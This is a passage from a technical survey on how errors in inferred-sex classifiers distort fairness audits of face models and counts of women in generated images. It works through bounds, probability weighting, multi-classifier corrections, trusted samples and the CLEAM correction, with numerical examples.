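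The size of the distortion depends on which cues the sex classifier uses. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) edited two images and found that FairFace's label depended mainly on hairstyle and facial hair. Make-up had little effect on one face, but make-up and brighter lighting together moved the other towards "male". This is only two images, but if a classifier's errors come mostly from hair length and the smile detector ignores hair length, the two models' errors could be close to independent.

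Direct evidence also shows that two face models can fail on related photographs. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) ran three sex classifiers and two face recognition systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, on about 127,000 police-style portraits. The recognition systems were more likely to fail to match a person's photographs with each other when a classifier had labelled some of them correctly and others incorrectly. These portraits had controlled lighting, plain backgrounds and neutral expressions, so errors may be more strongly linked in everyday photographs.

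The three sex classifiers also tended to mislabel the same photographs. Among 24,857 photographs of African-American women, Microsoft's service mislabelled 930, and both of the other classifiers also mislabelled 540 of those. If the three had made their errors independently, they would have shared about 11. Wrong entries in the records could also produce shared errors, but Qiu and colleagues had tried to remove them. They suggest unusual hair length and poor exposure as possible causes. This is weaker evidence about the audit itself, because sex classifiers should share more errors with each other than with a smile detector.

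Difficult photographs distort the gap mainly when the classifier's errors are uneven between the sexes. Suppose poor lighting causes most of the labelling errors, and the detector finds half of the mislabelled people of each sex. If the classifier mislabels 150 people of each sex, x and y are both 75, and the measured gap is still 10 points. If it instead mislabels 270 women and 30 men, its accuracy is still 97 per cent, but the detector finds 3,880 of 4,760 labelled women and 3,620 of 5,240 labelled men, a measured gap of 12.4 points. Many classifiers make most of their errors on one sex.

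The effect of misclassification also depends on the fairness measure. Suppose a sex classifier makes errors only on unsmiling women, much as InsightFace did worst on generated images of "unhappy" women. These errors affect demographic parity but not equal opportunity. In the earlier example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the demographic parity gap was 17 points. If the classifier labels 40 of the 400 unsmiling women as men and makes no other errors, it is 98 per cent accurate, but the measured gap rises to 20.7 points because the women's group loses 40 people, most of whom the detector correctly reported as not smiling.

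### Why the most accurate classifier may not be the best

The table gives the full results of the census experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, in which seven classifiers inferred sex from information such as occupation and marital status. Each measured gap is the income-predicting model's gap in equal opportunity. With the recorded sex, it was −0.1149. (The minus sign only reflects which group's rate the researchers subtracted.)

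| Classifier for sex | Accuracy (%) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46 | −0.1243 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.29 | −0.1450 |
| Support vector machine | 83.80 | −0.2045 |
| Logistic regression, five features | 83.43 | −0.1352 |
| Logistic regression, four features | 83.43 | −0.1454 |
| Small neural network | 83.35 | −0.1025 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.68 | −0.1200 |

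The least accurate classifier came closest to the true gap, and two classifiers with the same accuracy gave different estimates. Six of the seven overstated the gap, which independent errors would do only by chance. Awasthi and colleagues checked for independence on these data, using random forests for both models, and found that the errors were clearly not independent, probably because marital status and similar features help predict both sex and income. For example, a well-paid unmarried man might be labelled as a woman, and the income model might fail to identify him as a high earner. This would make the income model look worse for women than it is.

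The experiment shows that small differences in accuracy are a poor basis for choosing between classifiers. It does not show that accuracy is unimportant, because these classifiers differ in accuracy by less than two points. Very high accuracy does limit the error in the measured gap, which could be at most 0.2 points if the classifier in the 10,000-face example mislabelled only 5 women and 5 men.

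Awasthi and colleagues also prove that even the most accurate classifier possible can report the largest possible gap where there is none. In an artificial example, 200 of 3,400 people are smiling, half of them women. Half of the smiling women and half of the smiling men are in soft light, and the rest are in harsh light. All 1,600 unsmiling women are in soft light and all 1,600 unsmiling men are in harsh light. If a sex classifier can use only the lighting, its most accurate rule is to label everyone in soft light a woman and everyone in harsh light a man, which is right for 97 per cent of people. Suppose a bad smile detector reports a smile whenever the light is soft. It detects half of the smiling women and half of the smiling men, so its true gap is zero. But among smiling people, it detects everyone labelled "woman" and nobody labelled "man", so the measured gap is 100 points. The comparison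 includes only smiling people, and the classifier is right for only half of them. Its high accuracy comes entirely from the unsmiling people.

They also find that if errors are independent and the groups are equally large, a given number of errors distorts the measured gap least when all of them fall in one group. Suppose a classifier is wrong about a quarter of people and the true gap is 10 points. If it mislabels a quarter of the women and a quarter of the men, the gap measures as 5.0. If it mislabels half of the women and none of the men, everyone it labels as a woman is one, and the gap measures as 6.7. The difference hardly matters for face classifiers, since at 97 per cent accuracy the figures are 9.40 and 9.43. When errors are dependent, dividing them unevenly can distort the gap badly, as in the 12.4-point example above.

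### Fair on inferred groups, unfair on true ones

Developers also use inferred labels to correct a model, adjusting it until its outputs are the same for both labelled groups. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in which this adjustment completely equalizes outputs across the inferred groups but not across the true ones. They call the result folklore and say they could not find it written down.

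Their example has two groups of equal size, here 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and each person has a score between 0 and 1. Of the women, 800 have scores spread evenly below 0.5 and 200 have scores above 0.75. Of the men, 600 have scores between 0.5 and 0.75 and 400 have scores above 0.75. The most accurate way to guess sex from the score is to label everyone below 0.5 as a woman and everyone else as a man. This mislabels only the 200 women with scores above 0.75, so it is right for 90 per cent of people.

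The developer now wants the model's outputs to satisfy demographic parity. Adding 0.3 to the score of everyone labelled a woman, and subtracting 0.2 from the score of everyone labelled a man, spreads the outputs of both labelled groups evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. An audit with the same inferred labels would find no difference at all:

| Group | People | Output below 0.55 | Share below 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
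| Labelled women | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Labelled men | 1,200 | 600 | 50% |
| Women | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Men | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The true groups differ by 20 points because the 200 mislabelled women all have outputs above 0.55. If the errors were independent, a measured gap of zero would imply a true gap of zero. Generali Lince and colleagues also show that a model that is fair when it receives people's true sex can become unfair when it receives their inferred sex. In their example, 25 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other get an output in the top half of the range.

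Training a model to be fair to inferred groups can fail to make it fair to the true ones. But Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, found that it could make a model fairer to the true groups, although it usually reduced accuracy more than training with the true labels did. A developer can therefore reasonably expect some improvement, but a gap of zero between inferred groups is not evidence that the true gap is zero.

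## Bounding and correcting an audit that relies on inferred sex

A gap measured between inferred groups can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. An auditor can calculate how far off the gap might be, estimate the classifier's errors and correct for them, or find out the true sex of some of the people. Each option requires information or an assumption beyond the audit's own data.

### What two separate datasets cannot show

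The auditor of the smile detector typically has the two separate datasets described earlier, one with smile labels and the detector's outputs and the other with sex labels. Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) that none of the common fairness gaps can generally be determined from two such datasets, however many people they contain.

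For example, suppose 100 people in the audit get the same score from the attribute classifier. The auditor knows from the first dataset that the detector reports a smile for 80 of them, and from the second that 90 per cent of people with this score are women.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile reported | ? | ? | 80 |
| No smile reported | ? | ? | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The totals don't determine how many of the 10 men are among the 80 people the detector reports as smiling. If all 10 are, the detector reports a smile for 78 per cent of the women and every man. If none are, it reports a smile for 89 per cent of the women and no men. The demographic parity gap could therefore be anywhere from 22 points in men's favour to 89 points in women's favour. Adding more people with the same score would not narrow this range. Equal opportunity adds another unknown, because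 the auditor doesn't know how many of the smiling people are women.

In general, if a share s of the people with some score are women, and the detector reports a smile for a share t of them, then

max(0, s + t − 1) ≤ share who are women with a reported smile ≤ min(s, t)

In the example, this share is between 0.7 and 0.8. Kallus and colleagues combine these limits across all scores to get the narrowest range of gaps that is consistent with both datasets. The range is narrow when the scores almost perfectly predict either who is a woman or what the audited model outputs.

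They tried this on 14,903 American mortgage applications, inferring race from the applicant's county, income or both. Applicants had stated their race, so the true gaps were known. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. The ranges were much narrower in a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race closely.

Photographs are a special case because the detector's output depends only on the photograph. If the auditor knew the exact probability that the person in each photograph is a woman, they could calculate the demographic parity gap. But an attribute classifier's score is only an estimate of that probability, and Bharti and colleagues point out that calculating these ranges from whole images would be intractable. In practice, the auditor reduces each photograph to a score or a label, which makes the gap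 uncertain again.

### Weighting people by probability

An auditor can get a single estimate by making an assumption about the missing cell. Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly as a woman and partly as a man, in proportion to the classifier's score. If s is the probability that a person is a woman, and Ŷ is 1 when the model gives a positive output,

estimated rate for women = (sum of s × Ŷ) / (sum of s)

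The rate for men uses 1 − s in place of s.

In their example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one, weighting gives the true gap of 40 points, because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group. In their other example, the lender slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood, and weighting gives 18.4 points instead of the true 10. Assigning everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood is much less accurate, giving 46 points.

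Chen and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are correct, weighting is biased only if people with the same score are treated differently depending on their group. In their mortgage data, most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so weighting understated the approval gap.

Weighting is right if the detector treats a woman with an ambiguous face like a man with a similar face. This is nearly the opposite of assuming independent errors, which requires the detector to treat her like any other woman. If errors are independent, weighting shrinks the measured gap further than the errors alone do. In the earlier example of 10,000 smiling faces, independent errors reduced a true gap of 10 points to 9.4. If every score were 0.97 or 0.03, weighting would reduce it to 8.8.

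### A limit on the true gap

Bharti and colleagues need only the numbers of women and men the classifier mislabels, which its developer can measure on other photographs from the same population. They make no assumption about which people it mislabels. All quantities below except the two rates are shares of everyone in the audit.

- u_W: men labelled as women
- u_M: women labelled as men
- r_W and r_M: smiling people labelled as women and as men
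- q_W and q_M: the detector's measured true positive rates for those two groups

With D = u_M − u_W, define

B = r_W × q_W / (r_W + D) − r_M × q_M / (r_M − D)

K = 1 / (r_W + D) + 1 / (r_M − D)

Under the theorem, the true gap then lies between B − u_W × K and B + u_M × K. The guaranteed limit is whichever end is further from zero.

An example audit uses 20,000 faces, half of them women's and half of them smiling. The sex classifier mislabels 300 women and 300 men, so it is 97 per cent accurate. It labels 5,000 of the smiling people as women and 5,000 as men. The smile detector finds 4,000 of those labelled women and 3,500 of those labelled men, so the measured gap is 10 points. Here u_W and u_M are both 0.015, r_W and r_M are both 0.25, D is zero, B is 0.10 and K is 8. The true gap is therefore between −2 and 22 points, and the limit is 22.

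Counting people gives the same bounds. At the upper bound, all 600 mislabelled people are smiling, and the detector finds all the women among them and none of the men. Moving everyone to the correct group shows that it finds 4,300 of 5,000 women (86 per cent) and 3,200 of 5,000 men (64 per cent). At the lower bound, it finds all the mislabelled men and none of the mislabelled women, and the true gap is 2 points in men's favour.

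The range is this wide partly because the auditor does not know how many of the mislabelled people are smiling. If the developer also measured errors among smiling people and found that 150 of each sex were mislabelled, the range would narrow to between 4 and 16 points, which is the range for the 10,000 smiling faces in the previous section.

In each labelled group, the theorem requires the detector to find at least as many people as the classifier wrongly put there, and to miss at least as many. The auditor can check this from the data. In the example, the smallest of the four numbers is the 1,000 labelled women whose smiles the detector missed, which is above 300. A better detector might fail the check. If it missed only 150 of the 5,000, the upper end of the formula would require it to have missed 300 men among the labelled women, where it missed only 150 people in total. For equalized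 odds, the same condition applies to unsmiling people, so a detector with very few false positives would fail too.

In this example, the range extends four times the classifier's error rate on either side of the measured gap. The auditor can therefore be sure which sex the detector favours only if the classifier is more than 97.5 per cent accurate. If the measured gap were 2 points, the classifier would have to be more than 99.5 per cent accurate. The limit is also correct only if the error counts hold for the photographs in the audit. If the classifier actually mislabels 400 people of each sex, the limit is 26 points, not 22.

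### Adjusting a model to lower the limit

Bharti and colleagues also show how to adjust the audited model to make the limit as small as possible. The width of the range depends on the classifier's errors and the sizes of the labelled groups, not on the detector's rates. Changing the rates only moves the range up or down, so the limit is lowest when the range is centred on zero:

B + u_M × K = −(B − u_W × K), which gives B = −D × K / 2

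If the classifier mislabels equal numbers of women and men, D is zero and the best adjustment equalizes the measured rates. Otherwise, the best adjustment leaves a gap between them.

The paper gives this condition twice, with opposite signs for D in the denominators of B. The version in its theorem matches the derivation above, but the one in its optimization problem is wrong, which matters to anyone implementing the method. Suppose the classifier mislabels 450 women and 150 men, each labelled group still has 5,000 smiling people, and the detector finds 80 per cent of those labelled as men.

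| Condition | Found among labelled women (%) | Range for the true gap (points) | Limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal measured rates | 80.0 | −15.7 to 8.4 | 15.7 |
| Version in the theorem | 83.8 | −12.0 to 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Version in the optimization problem | 65.3 | −29.5 to −5.5 | 29.5 |

The adjustment changes some of the model's outputs at random. The probability of a change depends on the person's inferred label and the original output, and is set to keep the loss of accuracy small.

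The researchers tested the adjustment on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays that records each patient's sex. One network predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and another predicted the patient's sex with an error rate of 2.3 per cent. The adjustment lowered the guaranteed limit on the gap in true positive rates between the sexes from about 10 percentage points to 6, with a small loss of accuracy. The sex classifier made about twice as many errors in one direction as in the other, so equalizing the measured rates gave a weaker guarantee than the adjustment did.

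But lowering the maximum possible gap does not necessarily reduce the actual gap. The researchers could calculate the true gaps because CheXpert records sex, and they acknowledge that simply equalizing the rates left smaller gaps than their method did. They argue that an auditor without that record could not have known this. Their method therefore suits a developer who has to guarantee a maximum gap, but it may not be the best way to reduce the actual one.

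### Many groups at once

In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to overlapping groups, such as women, Black patients and Black women. They study whether a model's predicted probabilities are right for each group, rather than whether groups have equal rates.

Multiaccuracy concerns the average error in each group. For every member, the auditor subtracts the actual outcome (0 or 1) from the predicted probability, adds up the differences and divides the total by the number of people in the whole dataset. The size of the result is the group's violation. Multicalibration is stricter. It makes the same comparison separately among people with the same predicted probability, so that errors at different probabilities cannot cancel out. For either measure,

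true violation ≤ violation for the inferred group + min(e, √(e × MSE))

where e is the share of all people whom the classifier wrongly puts in or leaves out of the group, and MSE is the model's mean squared error. The auditor can calculate everything on the right without knowing anyone's true group.

The researchers inferred sex and race from 127,118 CheXpert scans and examined 14 groups. The misclassification rate was 2.7 per cent for women and 9.2 per cent for white patients. For a decision tree that predicted fluid around the lungs, adjusting the model using the inferred groups lowered the upper limit on its multicalibration error from about 0.42 to 0.13. Two other models already had limits of 0.11 and 0.12, and further adjustment made little difference.

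These limits offer little protection to small groups. The calculation divides by the number of people in the whole dataset, so a group's violation cannot exceed its share of those people. If a model were wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5 per cent of patients, the violation would be 0.05, well within a limit of 0.13.

### Correcting the gap with several classifiers

Zhu and colleagues estimate the true gap itself, without knowing anyone's sex. Their method relies on a transition matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to women and to men. For a classifier that mislabels 3 per cent of each sex, it is:

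| | Labelled woman | Labelled man |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Men | 0.03 | 0.97 |

With this table, an auditor can work backwards from the measured counts. When errors were independent in the example of 10,000 smiling faces, the detector found 3,985 people labelled as women and 3,515 labelled as men. If w and m are the numbers of women and men it really found,

0.97w + 0.03m = 3,985

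0.03w + 0.97m = 3,515

The solution is 4,000 women and 3,500 men, which restores the true gap of 10 points.

When the classifier's errors depend on the detector's, the correction needs a separate table for the people the detector found. In the case with a measured gap of 16 points, the detector missed every mislabelled woman and found every mislabelled man. Among the people it found, the classifier had therefore mislabelled none of the women and 150 of the 3,500 men. A table with those figures gives the right answer, while the overall table wrongly changes the gap from 16 points to 17. Zhu and colleagues call the correction with separate tables local and the correction with one overall table global.

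The auditor still has to estimate these tables without knowing anyone's sex, and the method needs three classifiers to do this. If they all have the same error rates, there are three unknowns: the share of women, the error rate for women and the error rate for men. One classifier gives only the share of people it labels as women. Two give the share both label as women and the share on whom they disagree. With three, the auditor can count the people who get three, two or one "woman" labels, which is enough to solve for all three unknowns. The classifiers must also do better than chance, because otherwise the auditor couldn't rule out a solution with "woman" and "man" swapped, which fits the same counts.

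The calculation works only if the three classifiers make their errors independently of one another among people of the same sex. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the method will overestimate their accuracy. For example, three copies of one classifier would always agree, so the method would estimate their error rates as zero and leave the measured gap unchanged.

Face classifiers probably do not meet this condition, since the three tested on police-style portraits shared far more mistakes than independent errors would produce. Zhu and colleagues recommend classifiers trained on different data, but poor lighting or unusual hair can mislead all of them. If the auditor has first names, a classifier that uses them would be more independent. Zhu and colleagues also suggest a chi-squared test of whether the classifiers' labels are related. But good classifiers agree mostly because they are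 right, so a test on the labels alone cannot separate shared accuracy from shared mistakes.

Their test on CelebA avoided this problem by using artificial errors. They audited a smile detector and inferred sex with DeepFace, then flipped some of DeepFace's labels at random to make them less accurate. They simulated the other two classifiers using these noisy labels and face embeddings. The table shows the error in each estimate of the demographic parity gap, as a percentage of the true gap.

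| Accuracy of the sex classifier (%) | Uncorrected | Probability weighting | Global correction | Local correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.44 | 7.37 | 11.65 | 20.58 | 5.05 |
| 75.54 | 30.21 | 31.57 | 24.25 | 13.10 |
| 65.36 | 51.32 | 54.56 | 19.42 | 10.47 |
| 58.45 | 77.76 | 78.39 | 9.41 | 19.80 |

The local correction was more accurate than the uncorrected estimate in every row. The global correction nearly tripled the error in the first row but was the best method in the last. Weighting was slightly worse than no correction in every row, as expected when most errors are random flips.

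Zhu and colleagues also tested the method with three real classifiers, which inferred race from names in the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and were 69 per cent accurate on average. Across seven audited models, the uncorrected demographic parity gap was off by 41 to 51 per cent. The global correction reduced this error to 11–31 per cent. The local correction did worse than the global one for every model, and slightly worse than no correction for two of them. It uses separate tables, each based on fewer people, and the researchers suspect that the independence condition fails more often within these smaller sets.

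The method therefore helps most when classifiers are weak, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage because weak classifiers reveal less about individuals. They expect a clear benefit when the error rate is at least 15 per cent or the true gap at least 10 points. A good face classifier leaves much less to correct, because independent errors then shrink the gap only slightly. The greater danger is that the classifier's errors depend on the same features as the detector's, and three face classifiers that share those errors would not reveal it. (CLEAM, a method for correcting counts of women and men, also uses the classifier's error rates, but measures them on labelled images.)

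### A small sample with trusted labels

If the auditor can learn the true sex of some people in the audit, for example by asking them, this sample gives some information about the missing cells. The simplest approach is to ignore the sex classifier and calculate the gap from the sample alone. This requires no assumption about the classifier's errors, but it is imprecise. With 100 smiling women and 100 smiling men, and true positive rates of about 80 and 70 per cent, the gap has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 3,600 smiling people of each sex.

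Awasthi and colleagues instead use the sample to estimate the classifier's error rates, then enlarge the measured gap to undo the shrinkage that independent errors cause. In their experiment on English and German footballers, where independence was plausible, the corrected estimate was off by an average of 5.4 points with 100 trusted labels and 4.6 points with 250. Calculating the gap from the 100 labeled players alone gave an average error of 8.4 points, about the same as using inferred nationality without correction.

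The same correction failed on the census records, where the classifier's errors were not independent. It was still more accurate than the estimate from the sample alone, but the uncorrected gap was closer to the truth than either. The errors had exaggerated the gap in those records, and the correction, designed for errors that shrink the gap, enlarged it further.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore derive a formula that holds without independence. Besides the classifier's overall error rates for women and men, it uses the error rates among people whom the audited model found. To estimate these with few trusted labels, they propose active sampling, which chooses the people to ask about:

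1. Draw a random batch of people with a positive outcome, such as smiling people.
2. Rank them by how close the classifier's score is to 0.5.
3. Find out the true sex of the most uncertain ones and update the error rates.
4. Repeat until the error rates stop changing.

On the census records, this method needed far fewer trusted labels than random sampling to get close to the true gap. But it comes with no theoretical guarantee, and it can miss errors that the classifier makes with confidence. IBM's test of its own service showed that face classifiers make such errors.

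A random sample avoids that weakness and can be precise if the auditor uses it to correct the inferred labels instead of replacing them. Suppose the auditor obtains the true sex of 1,000 of the 10,000 smiling people, chosen at random, and learns that the classifier mislabelled 15 women and 15 men. The detector found 9 of those women and 12 of those men. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 150 mislabelled women, 90 of them found, and 150 mislabelled men, 120 of them found. These errors raised the measured gap to 11.2 points in the earlier example, so moving these people to the correct groups brings it back to 10. The margin of error for these 10,000 faces is about 2 points either way, compared with about 5 if the gap is calculated from the 1,000 people alone. The correction is more precise because only the mislabelled people contribute to its uncertainty.

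The labels must come from a random sample, not from whoever volunteers. If transgender people are less willing to answer, for example, the sample will understate the classifier's errors. If the "trusted" labels come from people who look at the photographs, the corrected gap is between groups defined by perceived gender, even if the sample is large.

Developers face a similar problem when they use a small sample to train a fair model. In *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*, Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained models on census data with the protected attribute available for less than 1 per cent of people. Models trained as if those few labels were complete could not reach the fairness levels that full data allowed. They got much closer when they were required to be fair on many random subsets of the sample at once.

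### Choosing a method

| Method | Extra information needed | Main assumption | Result | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | Accurate probabilities from the classifier | The model treats women and men with the same score alike | One estimate | It treats them differently |
| Worst-case limit | Numbers of women and men mislabelled | Those numbers hold for the audited photographs | A guaranteed range | The range is too wide to be useful |
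| Three classifiers | Two more classifiers | The classifiers err independently of one another | One estimate | They share mistakes |
| Correction for independent errors | About 100 or more trusted labels | The classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's output | One estimate with a margin of error | Both models rely on the same features |
| Correction from a random sample | About 1,000 trusted labels | The sample is random | One estimate with a margin of error | Many people decline to answer |

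Running two more classifiers costs little, while contacting 1,000 people may be slow or impossible. But for a face audit, the trusted sample is usually worth the expense. The worst-case range in the example of 20,000 faces extends 12 points either side of the measured gap, about the same margin as a sample of only 200 smiling people with trusted labels and no classifier at all. (The two are not equivalent, since the range is a guarantee and the margin of error is exceeded about one time in 20.)

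The worst-case limit is most useful when the auditor cannot learn anyone's sex but the classifier's developer has published reliable error rates for similar photographs. An auditor who can measure the classifier's errors on the audited photographs also learns which of the mislabelled people the detector found, and so does not need to assume the worst case for them.

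## Counting women and men in generated images and datasets

Counting the women in a set of images is easier than comparing how a model treats women and men, because there is no audited model whose output could correlate with the classifier's errors. To correct the count, an auditor needs only the share of women whom the classifier labels as men and the share of men whom it labels as women. It is hard to know whether those error rates hold for the images being counted.

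Much of this counting concerns image generators. An auditor enters a prompt such as "a photo of a surgeon" a hundred times and counts how many of the pictures show women. Other auditors count the women and men in the web images that developers use to train these generators.

### What makes a label correct when nobody was photographed

A generated face has an appearance but no sex, legal sex or gender identity, because it does not belong to a real person. Its perceived gender therefore cannot differ from any of these, which removes one of the two kinds of error that affect labels for real people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* accordingly treats its labels as a measure of how generators depict gender, not of anyone's identity.

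That leaves two possible reference labels. One is viewers' judgment of whether the face looks like a woman or a man, and the other is the sex the auditor named in the prompt. Viewers may disagree about an androgynous face, in which case neither "woman" nor "man" is simply correct. The generator may also not have produced a face of the sex named in the prompt, which may have happened with some of the "unhappy" women in the study by Doh and colleagues.

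### Correcting a count

Teo and colleagues developed a correction called Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM). To test it, they needed generated images with trusted labels, but no such collection existed. They took images from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, both trained on CelebA-HQ, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label about 9,000 from each. They added about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion, using prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and ended with "an individual", "a human being", "one person" or "a person".

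The workers labelled 64.2 per cent of the StyleGAN2 faces and 65.6 per cent of the StyleSwin faces as women. For Stable Diffusion, the share was 22.6 per cent when the prompt used "one person" and 54.8 per cent when it used "a person".

The correction starts from how a classifier arrives at its count. Let p be the true share of women, a_W the share of women whom the classifier labels correctly, and a_M the same for men. The people labelled "woman" are the women it gets right plus the men it gets wrong:

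measured share = p × a_W + (1 − p) × (1 − a_M)

Solving for p gives

p = (measured share − (1 − a_M)) / (a_W + a_M − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

One of the classifiers, a ResNet-18, labelled 94.7 per cent of women and 98.3 per cent of men correctly on real photographs. At those rates, out of 1,000 StyleGAN2 faces it would label 34 of the 642 women as men and 6 of the 358 men as women, and so count 614 women. The measured share was in fact 0.610. The correction gives

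(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1) = 0.593 / 0.930 = 0.638

The uncorrected share was 3.2 percentage points too low, and the corrected one is 0.4 points too low.

The table gives this result and four others, as percentages. The last column applies the formula to the published inputs.

| Images | Classifier | Women correct | Men correct | True share of women | Measured | Corrected, as published | Corrected, recalculated |
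|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 98.3 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 80.1 | 91.9 | 64.2 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| StyleGAN2 | CLIP | 99.8 | 97.5 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 99.8 | 97.5 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 99.8 | 97.5 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

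Some of the published corrected figures differ slightly from what the formula gives with the paper's own inputs, and these published figures are closer to the truth than the recalculated ones. The recalculated figures are still much more accurate than the uncorrected ones.

An uncorrected count is right when the classifier mislabels equal numbers of women and men. The ResNet-18 does worse on women, so its count is right when about 24 per cent of the faces are women. It undercounts women when their share is higher and overcounts them when it is lower. CLIP does worse on men, so it overcounts women unless they make up more than about 93 per cent of the images. Teo and colleagues also tested a classifier with nearly equal error rates on real CelebA photographs. Its uncorrected count was almost perfect when half the people were women (50.1 per cent) but 2 points too low when 90 per cent were.

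### Percentages of a percentage

Teo and colleagues report an error of 4.98 per cent for the ResNet-18 on StyleGAN2. This is a relative error, the 3.2-point shortfall divided by the true share of 64.2 per cent. Dividing the shortfall by the men's share instead would give 8.9 per cent.

Their most striking figure is an error of 9.14 per cent from CLIP, despite its average accuracy of 98.7 per cent across the two sexes. The prompt ended in "an individual", and only 186 of the 1,000 faces were women. CLIP labelled almost all the women correctly but also labelled about 2 per cent of the 814 men as women, which added roughly 17 people to the group of 186. It therefore overestimated the share of women by 1.7 percentage points, which is 9 per cent of the women's share but 2 per cent of the men's.

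The 1.7-point error is trivial when checking whether Stable Diffusion generates as many women as men from that prompt, because the share of women is more than 30 points below half. But it makes the estimate 9 per cent too high, which may be too crude for measuring how rare women are in the output.

The paper's reported intervals cover only part of the uncertainty in its estimates. Each measurement averaged 30 batches of 400 images drawn from the labelled set. If the 2,000 Stable Diffusion images were split evenly, each prompt had only about 500, so the batches contained mostly the same pictures. The intervals describe how well the method recovers the share of women among those 500 images. As an estimate of what Stable Diffusion would produce in the long run, the 18.6 per cent is itself uncertain by about 3 points either way.

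### Gains smaller than the error

Developers have proposed several ways to make image generators draw women and men equally often, and they usually measure success with a classifier. Teo and colleagues compared three such results with the 4.98 per cent error they had measured. Importance weighting had improved on its baseline by 2.35 per cent. Two later methods, the second by Teo and colleagues themselves, had improved on importance weighting by 0.75 and 0.32 per cent. They concluded that classifier errors cast doubt on gains this small.

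That conclusion needs a qualification. If the same classifier measures both generators and has the same error rates on both, most of its error cancels out of the comparison:

measured difference = (a_W + a_M − 1) × true difference

The multiplier for the ResNet-18 is 0.93, so a real gain of 2 points would be measured as 1.9. A classifier can therefore misstate both shares by 3 points and still get the difference between them nearly right. The measured difference becomes unreliable if the classifier makes more errors on one generator's faces than on the other's, and a method that changes how a generator draws people could easily cause that.

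Chance is a more serious problem for the smallest gain, 0.32 per cent, which corresponds to a change in the share of one sex from about 42.43 to 42.57 per cent, or 0.14 points. Even a perfect classifier would need nearly two million images from each generator to tell those two shares apart reliably.

Importance weighting still improved balance after the measurements were corrected. Teo and colleagues trained one generator without it and one with it. The measured share of women was 72.7 per cent without weighting and 68.0 per cent with it, and the corrected shares were 73.8 and 69.0 per cent. Both generators were slightly less balanced than first measured, but the improvement was almost the same size.

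### Error rates from real photographs

The correction depends on accurate error rates, which developers normally measure on real photographs because labelled generated faces are scarce. Teo and colleagues used their hand-labelled generated images to check whether rates from photographs also hold for generated faces. On StyleGAN2 faces, the ResNet-18 labelled 94.0 per cent of women and 98.4 per cent of men correctly, almost the same as on photographs. On StyleSwin faces, its error rate for men was 3.4 per cent, double the 1.7 per cent on photographs. For the Stable Diffusion prompts, CLIP's rates were within about a percentage point of those on CelebA-HQ. Using rates from generated faces instead of photographs lowered the average relative error of four corrected StyleGAN2 counts only from 0.90 to 0.68 per cent.

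The test was favourable to the classifiers, however, because they had been trained on CelebA-HQ, the same collection used to train StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. The Stable Diffusion images resembled that collection less, but they were still plain portraits generated from neutral prompts.

Other evidence is less reassuring. In tests by Lafargue and colleagues, FairFace mislabelled 2.8 per cent of CelebA photographs and 5.5 per cent of generated faces. Doh and colleagues found far larger losses of accuracy when a prompt asked for an "unhappy" or "unattractive" woman.

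A modest change in the error rates can spoil a correction. Suppose the ResNet-18 had correctly labelled 90 per cent of the women in the StyleGAN2 images instead of 94.7. It would then have measured their share as 58.4 per cent. Correcting this with the error rates from photographs would have raised it to 61.0 per cent. The result would still be 3.2 points too low, an error as large as the one the correction was supposed to remove.

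### How recent audits check their classifiers

Most auditors of image generators do not correct their counts for classifier errors. They check the classifier in some way and then argue that its errors could not explain their findings. These checks vary widely.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and labelled them with DeepFace. DeepFace labelled 76.4 per cent of them as men. One of the two authors checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that a second reviewer would have helped, but argue that only an implausibly large error, all in one direction, could explain a figure so far from half.

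The size of the imbalance does not by itself rule out classifier error. If half of the people were women, DeepFace must have labelled more than half of those women as men. It had an even higher error rate in the study by Doh and colleagues, where it labelled about 90 per cent of the "unhappy" women from a later version of Stable Diffusion as men.

The 50 images are better evidence. With 48 agreements out of 50, the true rate of disagreement is unlikely to be above about 14 per cent. Even if every disagreement was a woman labelled as a man, men would still make up about 63 per cent of the images.

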